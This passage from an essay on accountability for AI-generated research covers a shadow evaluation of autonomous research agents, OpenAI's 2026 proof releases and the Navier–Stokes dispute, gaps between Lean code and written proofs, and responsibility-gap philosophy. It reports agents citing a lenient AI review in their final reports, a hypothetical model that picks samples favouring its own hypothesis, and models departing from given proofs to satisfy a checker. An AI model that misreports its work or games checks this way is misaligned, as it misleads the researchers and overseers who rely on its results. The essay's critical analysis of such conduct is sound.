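Kirgis and colleagues set out to test AI agents on research that has no ready-made score. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who catalogued data leakage. They took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how far people can structure and control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it learned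 from. Because the papers were not public, an agent could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The team call this a shadow evaluation.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing credit and full internet access. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

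The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable. But the agents lacked judgement. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours and spent the remaining days defending a modest negative result. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

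The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. Over about fifteen rounds, their own review program never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But its usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, these results don't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

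The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software to see whether the problems were specific to one company's model. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset instead of an artificial one.

The study is independent of the companies, but its team has interests of its own. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. The graders are coauthors of the study, had spent months on a different approach to the same question, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample. However, the low scores would be hard to explain by bias alone, because both papers also broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected unread.

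The study is consistent with Anthropic's figure, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks at Anthropic and still be unable to produce one good paper alone. Anthropic counted tasks inside projects that people were supervising, and many of those tasks are presumably engineering, which the agents in the study did well. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a whole project and no supervisor. Together, the findings suggest that people still supply most of the judgement about which results are worth having, at least with the models in the study.

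Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They are still seeking access. There may be good safety reasons for the limit, but it prevents outsiders from testing the company's strongest model on the work that the company says its models increasingly lead.

### Replication, access and registration

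Replication by outsiders worked fairly well for the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues needed the published X-ray patterns and a knowledge of crystals, but not the robots. However, it took a long time, and the first claim had already spread worldwide. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that an attempt to make a material can take months and that somebody then has to interpret the result. Mathematical proofs from OpenAI's models are easier to check than new materials when they are in a form that a program can verify.

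A developer can make replication easier by choosing a test that others set and whose results are physically measured rather than judged by a model. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a trial in which two of its models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Many of the targets came from a public benchmark by Adaptyv Bio, a company that measures such proteins in automated laboratories, so readers can compare the results with published ones. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Adaptyv Bio has a commercial interest in AI companies that need laboratory measurements, so it is not a wholly disinterested partner.

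Replicating a discovery does not show who made it. To test whether Claude could find ART with little guidance, an outside group would have to give the same version of the model the same instruction several times, block its access to anything published since, and count how often it flagged the repeats. Unpublished work is best for such a test, as in the shadow evaluations. Mestre's dissertation would have been suitable if he had not already shared it with Claude.

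Most of these tests require access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the company was repeating a plan it had already announced. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the automation index. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company thinks other laboratories could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

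A simple validation would not be expensive. If evaluators drew 400 of the 15,000 tasks at random and had people grade them without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate, to within about four percentage points, what share of the tasks Claude leads. The graders' disagreements would also show how clear the line between AL3 and AL4 is. How useful such evaluators are will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's consent.

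Registering predictions in advance takes fewer resources than replication or access. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where developers would enter every hypothesis their AI systems generate before anyone tests it. This would expose selective reporting, because readers could see how many hypotheses had failed. The A-Lab's developers would also have had to define "novel" before counting their successes.

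Kirgis and colleagues similarly recorded their own expectations by asking twelve of their coauthors, before sharing any results, what the agents would achieve. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to select or massage their results, but the team found no significant cheating. Without the survey, the coauthors could have later believed that they had predicted these outcomes.

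Registration works less well for an open search. Anthropic's scientists could not have predicted the repeats, since they had asked Claude to surprise them. They could still have registered the search, including the instruction, the databases, the number of agents and what would count as a discovery. They could also have recorded what each of them already knew about unusual reverse transcriptases. These records would have made Mestre's objection much easier to assess.

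## Proofs produced by AI companies' models in 2026

Mathematics should be the easiest science in which to hold AI developers accountable for their claims, because anyone with the right training can check a published proof without a laboratory, and a computer can check one written in Lean. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of proofs produced by its unreleased models, and a mathematician at Anthropic later announced an even more famous one. Many mathematicians complained that the companies had not done the rest of an author's job, such as citing earlier work and explaining the argument.

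### The unit-distance problem and the Leiden Declaration

OpenAI had already withdrawn one claim of this kind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who later became a co-author of the gluon paper, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom lists a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had only found papers he had missed.

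In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured about 80 years ago that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this. Futurism quotes OpenAI's claim that AI had, for the first time, "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". A footnote in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, lists five later papers that build on the disproof.

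Meanwhile, mathematicians were trying to agree on rules. About 60 people, including computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which it published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

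The working group's central rule is that responsibility for the correctness of a published argument and the completeness of its citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". Credit also belongs to people, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Automated tools often fail to cite their sources, so authors must search for the work that made a result possible and say openly if they can't trace it.

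The group also objected to companies that announce results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that commercial interest was driving AI proofs "behind closed doors". For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but didn't publish the methods in a journal until more than a year later.

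### Ten results and a policy on credit

The Declaration's central rule assumes that a paper has human authors, but OpenAI's next papers had none. In August the company announced ten results, in fields ranging from sphere packing to cryptography, that an internal version of its Astra model had found with about $2,000 of computing. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result.

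OpenAI named no people as authors. It argued that attribution should reflect how a result came about, and that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what both the system and the people had done. But its staff had helped with the manuscripts and the Lean code, and the company said, "we take responsibility for their correctness".

OpenAI's position is closer to the Declaration than it may look. OpenAI and the working group agree that people have to answer for errors, and neither suggests that a model could. They disagree about credit. OpenAI has a good reason to leave its staff off the byline, since naming them there could mislead readers.

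However, the usual complaint about attribution is that a model may use earlier researchers' ideas without citing them. One of the ten results was a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structures can approximate. Nobody had known whether such groups exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the new result bridged the gap between two earlier papers. OpenAI's own principle would require it to credit the people who wrote those papers, because their work is part of how the result came about. A statement that the system generated the argument is accurate about OpenAI's staff but leaves out these earlier researchers.

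### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. A smooth outside force can make a still fluid spin in a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit.

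About 10,000 agents worked on the problem in parallel and reached a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* gives OpenAI's estimate that the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a related problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force, which others had largely overlooked, might be enough to make the equations break down. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach with the help of language models. On 15 August they proved that the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in this way.

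Nobody disputes that a rumour prompted OpenAI to start work. The company says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розв'язала задачу на мільйон і потрапила в гучний науковий скандал* reports that the two had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that Buckmaster suspects the company may have trained its model on their sessions. He also says that an OpenAI employee asked him at a meeting on 6 September why he would ruin his career.

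Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. The company writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

Some news reports make the accusation sound firmer than it is. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that both men allege OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. But in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech summary of New York Times reporting, Buckmaster says only that it remains unclear whether mathematicians had unknowingly supplied information that helped the model.

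Some evidence supports OpenAI. It proved a different result about the Euler equations, without an outside force, and it says the proofs differ significantly. It also says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow a force, so the agents did not need a hint to try adding a force. But different proofs can share a helpful idea, and Buckmaster, like Mestre, cannot check what the company trained its model on.

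The mathematician Terence Tao warns that researchers may stop telling each other what they are working on if a rumour is enough to make a company spend millions of dollars to reach a result first. His concern doesn't depend on who is right about the data.

### What a Lean check establishes

The Lean proof was OpenAI's strongest evidence that the result was correct. A person or an AI system writes a Lean proof by stating the theorem in Lean's language, using precise definitions, and then supplying the steps. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the program accepts the whole file, and nobody has added an axiom or left a placeholder for a missing step, the formal theorem is true unless the program has a bug. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run a public Lean file, so readers can check the mathematics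 without relying on the company.

AI has made formal checks of proofs much cheaper. Cook (2026) assumes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, or 800 hours a page. The estimate is rough, but a company would find even a tenth of those hours hard to pay for.

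A Lean check leaves two questions unanswered. One, as with the encryption proof, is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative and Lean rounds the answer up to zero. No mathematician would be misled by that line, but the same convention could go unnoticed in a definition on which a long theorem depends. Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

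The other open question is whether the formal proof is the same as the proof in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin with a simple theorem, that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for it in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the proof the model had been given was still wrong.

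They found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof too. One concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a certain direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that a function F, or any of its derivatives up to order r, can reach. OpenAI's paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where C may depend on m. The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4. Including another derivative can only make the right-hand side larger, so the Lean version promises less.

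Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and must show that a certain sum over them is finite. The difference comes from how fast the terms shrink. In the paper, the term for a wave of frequency k shrinks like 1/k³. In two dimensions there are roughly k such waves, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative. Lean did not check the paper's bound, though nothing here suggests that the bound is wrong.

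Elsewhere the Lean proof uses a different argument to estimate the effect of pressure, and its bound includes an additional quantity. The two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until the checker accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code follows the same reasoning as the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can get its code accepted only by departing from that proof.

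They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof would still establish the theorem, but the paper would need ordinary peer review. This matters most to people who want to build on the paper. A mathematician who uses the bound with m + 4 relies on a step that no computer has confirmed.

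Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their result concerns the worst possible texts, so a person can still compare one paper with one Lean file. They did this for these two bounds and found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

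### The medallists' letter and AGMAI

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement and the race behind it with an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that the companies' rush to solve problems harms mathematics. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times article, they added that ideas conceived by AI will never fully come alive unless trained mathematicians develop them.

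By then OpenAI had another release to plan. It had said in September that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but had not named them. It approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members only advise, and they state that companies remain responsible for their own decisions.

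AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI wants any mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof to publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks about it.

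A proof that nobody understands is the harder case. A strict reading of Resnik's argument about understanding would rule out publishing it. AGMAI instead recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible and take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand them, even when a company cannot explain a proof itself. Companies should help pay for that work but not direct it.

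AGMAI also stated that it does not endorse the practice of testing advanced mathematical problems on closed models, and asked companies to stop.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. By that count, OpenAI published a result for about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

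About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, leaving some 216 without one. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had been withdrawn, and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level. The 17 faults are few for so many papers, but they are only the ones found in four days.

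Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relays reporting by Scientific American, describes a range of reactions to OpenAI's release of 700 mathematical works produced by AI. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain possibly serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a display of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

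OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's recommendations. It followed some more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| The model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning for each result | It did not name the model. It published ten summaries of reasoning and, according to Leech and colleagues, the prompts for the same ten results. |
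| Time and cost for each result | It gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | It used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives. |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | It supplied them for about 42% of results and promised more. |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | It gave statistics on attempts. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. |
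| Money for human understanding | It promised workshops, conferences and special programmes. |
| An end to testing advanced problems on closed models | It defended the testing as important. |

Accounts differ on how many of the prompts OpenAI published. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, says that the company published none. Either way, most remain unpublished, and it is hard to see why. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. If so, publishing the prompts would take little work and would let readers see how much help the model had.

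Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, generated some of the questions, because those questions are very specialised or run against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI was less open with its next major result, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. It announced the proof on 26 October along with two other results, and released the model's output for those two but withheld the proof. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a proof of existence would show that the theory rests on sound mathematics. Proving existence is one half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", remains unsolved.

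*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics website, quotes OpenAI as saying that the work was so long and complex that it delayed release until the Lean version was complete. That version was finished on 16 October. The company then gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for immediate release.

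On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the formal version corresponded to the problem. Nobody had yet reported this check of the statement for the October manuscripts, and five experts in the field were well placed to make it. But they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, and OpenAI had still not shared the proof when Mint published its article. Caution about a false theorem could no longer explain why OpenAI had not shared it, since the committee had just vouched for the theorem.

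Anthropic's side has not released more readable proofs. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper in English. Independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted the proof. A week later, Vedomosti described the claim as still under assessment, though some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes far fewer definitions than stating the existence of Yang–Mills theory, so it should be easier to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

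### Who fulfilled which duty

In August, when OpenAI had ten results, each with a Lean proof, it accepted full responsibility for their correctness. In October it described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. The warning was honest, but it left much of the checking to readers. Outside experts found the error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers. The company fulfilled part of its duty by correcting the record, and it keeps a public history of the changes.

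Attribution was better in some respects than critics had feared. OpenAI openly said that a machine had produced the arguments, and it recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for their Euler result. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the October papers he looked at cited other authors better. But OpenAI promised to improve the citations in future releases, and the proofs can rely very heavily on earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem and is a member of AGMAI, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

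The companies have done least to fulfil their duty to explain. Information Age's article reports that a colleague of its writer tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Vedomosti reports that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified the project of Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London. He is glad that the problem is solved, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof even now. OpenAI has promised workshops that may eventually help people like him.

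It is also unclear who should answer questions about the papers. The announcements list "OpenAI" as their author, whereas Ragavan signed his encryption proof and declared himself accountable for it. Readers can report an error to OpenAI and may get a correction, but being answerable for a proof also requires understanding it well enough to answer questions about it. When Hansen's team found that the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code differed, OpenAI said it was *possible* that there were two proofs, whereas an author who understood both the paper and the code would have known whether there were.

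OpenAI could keep its policy on credit and still name, for each paper, a person who has checked it and will answer for it, much like Earp's certifying author. But requiring a competent human for each of 722 manuscripts would slow their release, and AGMAI wants significant results out as soon as possible. A reasonable compromise would be to release everything promptly, label the papers that nobody has understood, and call a result finished only when somebody will take responsibility for it.

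### The value of the results

The results may be important despite these complaints. One of the October papers claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved it would receive an "instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Witten regards the Yang–Mills proof as a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work.

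A correct proof is useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians learn which answer is true, so they can stop looking for a counterexample or for a proof that does not exist, and they can study the new proof. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who supervises Kim, considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. She still wants to know why the answer is right, and she worries about AI companies gaining control of the field.

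Human readers can also find results in a proof that the company releasing it did not announce. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian report on a New Scientist article of 4 December, describes a case from theoretical computer science. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also solves a harder problem than the one the company had set. The problem concerns how large a circuit must be to carry out certain computations. The solution was already in the published paper, but recognising it required knowledge of the field.

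## Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

A false proof mostly wastes mathematicians' time, but a false finding in medicine can injure people. Suppose the paper from the invented project reaches a hospital while the second laboratory is still trying to repeat the result. The antihistamine has a long safety record, and the usual treatment for the resistant strain is a stronger antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. An ethics committee therefore allows doctors to give 20 patients the antihistamine with penicillin instead. The combination does not work, and six patients become much sicker before the doctors change the treatment. Two of them die, and their families want to know who is to blame. According to one well-known argument, nobody may be to blame in such cases.

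### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, who then worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument concerns machines that learn, whose makers give up some control because they do not write the rules themselves. In steps, the argument is:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she could control the machine and foresee what it would do.
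2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can fully foresee or control its behaviour.
3. The machine cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

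Many people seem not to share the third premise. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and the AI systems involved. But this is evidence about whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. The second premise can also mislead if it suggests that users control nothing. Bisht and colleagues point out that people still set the problem in several celebrated successes of AI in science. But the users of an agent lack control over many of the later steps.

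Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) apply the argument to science in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, published in the Hastings Center Report. They compare researchers who rely too heavily on AI agents to drivers who crash while using a Tesla's driving assistance. An AI agent cannot be accountable because it is not a moral agent. People who lacked training, did not know the system's limits or could not check its results would not be fully responsible either. The essay mentions medical practice as one area where errors from relying too heavily on AI agents could do harm.

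Each of these excuses fits somebody in the invented laboratory. The student had no training with agents, the principal investigator did not know that the agent had written its own outlier rule, and neither could have checked the full log. But the university could have trained the student, and the principal investigator could have asked what the agent did with the data. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep and crashes is usually to blame, even though he had no control at the time, because he chose to keep driving while tired. The comparison with Tesla drivers therefore supports blame at least as well as it supports a gap in responsibility.

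### A careful laboratory

The invented laboratory was too careless to be a fair test of Matthias's argument. In a careful version, the agent proposes the same drug and picks five of the 60 strains of resistant bacteria in the freezer because these five grow reliably. Experts at the time would accept that reason and consider five strains enough. People lay out the plates, repeat the experiment by hand and ask an outside statistician to read the script. The drug does make all five strains vulnerable to penicillin.

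But nobody, including the model company, knows that the model tends to pick samples on which its own hypothesis will succeed. The five strains share an unusual weakness that the strains in the hospital's patients lack, so the treatment fails and the same number of patients die.

Someone might object that the laboratory should have picked the strains at random. If so, it was at fault, and the objection shows how hard it is to think of a case in which no reasonable precaution would have helped. But if the laboratory did everything that anyone could reasonably expect, neither its principal investigator nor the company is to blame for the deaths, and Matthias's conclusion seems right.

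### The problem of many hands

The original laboratory failed because of an older problem, that of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome and none of them controls the whole. Political theorists were writing about it by 1980, with government officials in mind. One way to distinguish it from Matthias's gap is to ask whether the people involved would have found the error by pooling what they knew. Those in the original laboratory would have found it in an afternoon, but those in the careful laboratory would not have found it at all, because none of them had the missing fact.

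*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's principle that accountability makes sense only when the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. This helps to explain why the original laboratory is so hard to judge. The model company knew about the fault, while the principal investigator could have stopped the paper. Better communication would have told the investigator about the fault, but it would not have helped the careful laboratory, which needed someone to discover the model's tendency first.

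### What is missing in a responsibility gap

Writers on AI often conflate these situations, partly because they define a responsibility gap differently. For Matthias, there is a gap when nobody is responsible. For Hosseini and colleagues, there is a gap when no one bears *full* responsibility, though several people may each bear some. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, a short summary of their essay, warns that there may be no *clear* human responsible. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) similarly describes a gap as a situation in which it is indeterminate who can justifiably be held responsible.

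Whether the original laboratory has a responsibility gap depends on the definition. It has no gap in Matthias's sense, because the principal investigator deserves some of the blame, but it has one in Hosseini and colleagues' sense, because she does not deserve all of it. If a gap only means that nobody is clearly responsible, a good inquiry might close it. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) write in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that assigning responsibility is challenging when an AI's flawed analysis influences public policy. That difficulty is a good reason to hold an inquiry, but weak evidence that the inquiry would find nobody at fault.

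In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) had already complained that the debate rarely specifies which kind of responsibility is missing, and they distinguished four kinds.

A *culpability gap* exists when people have a legitimate excuse for harm because a system made the harm harder to predict or control. Matthias described this gap, and the careful laboratory has one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that angry people will look for a scapegoat. After the hospital deaths, the easiest person to scapegoat would be the student who filled the plates.

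A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their reasons to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient. Asking for such an explanation is ordinary, and the person asking may not want to blame anyone. This gap is probably the most common one in research with AI. If a patient's daughter asks the doctor why an antihistamine should have helped, the doctor can only refer her to the paper. The principal investigator cannot explain the plate layout to anyone, and she would have been equally unable to if the drug had worked.

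Public bodies also have to explain their decisions to the public. A *public accountability gap* opens when discretion over those decisions moves to technical experts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. Most laboratory research involves no such decisions, but a regulator makes one when it approves a drug because of an agent's finding, as does a health ministry when it changes its guidelines for the same reason. If the hospital is public, an inquiry can question the ethics committee, but it may have no power to make a foreign company explain how it trained the model.

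An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, the tool builder tested whether her agent could analyse a plate, but never asked what would happen if doctors acted on its results. This gap exists before any harm occurs, so people can close it in advance.

### Blame for choosing the tool

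One reply to Matthias is that people who use a machine they know to be unpredictable are to blame for taking that risk. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't foresee which child. As with the misuse of research AI, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame.

The reply challenges the first premise, which sets a high standard for blame. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes one standard based on intention, which requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, and another based on negligence, which requires only that the person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The original principal investigator is innocent by the first standard because she did not know about the eight wells, but probably not by the second, since she could have foreseen that an agent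 nobody had properly tested might make mistakes.

But the reply fails in the case of the careful laboratory. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility for machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them, and this laboratory took good precautions. Anyone who still blames it would have to say that nobody should use such an agent for findings that might reach patients. That amounts to giving up the machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic. The rule would be defensible for some uses, but it would also prevent whatever good the agents could do for patients.

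Even in the original laboratory, the choice of tool explains blame for taking a risk better than it explains blame for two deaths. Another laboratory head could be just as careless and publish a false result that no doctor ever reads. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether the first head deserves more blame. If the two are equally to blame, part of the families' question has no answer, and that would be true even if a person had written the faulty script.

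### Bad luck

Other philosophers doubt that AI creates a new problem. Daniel Tigard denies that it has opened a new responsibility gap, and Peter Königs asks why we should be concerned about one if it exists. *The Accountability Horizon* describes deflationists as people who expect existing institutions to cope with any remaining uncertainty. The deflationist view is easier to assess if we first consider the example without the AI.

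Suppose 15 of the careful laboratory's 60 strains have the unusual weakness and a technician draws five strains by lot. All five will have the weakness about once in 1,800 draws. If that happened and patients died, hardly anyone would speak of a responsibility gap. People would call it terrible luck, the authors would correct the paper, and the hospital would go back to the stronger antibiotic. On this view, there is no reason to react differently if a machine chose the strains.

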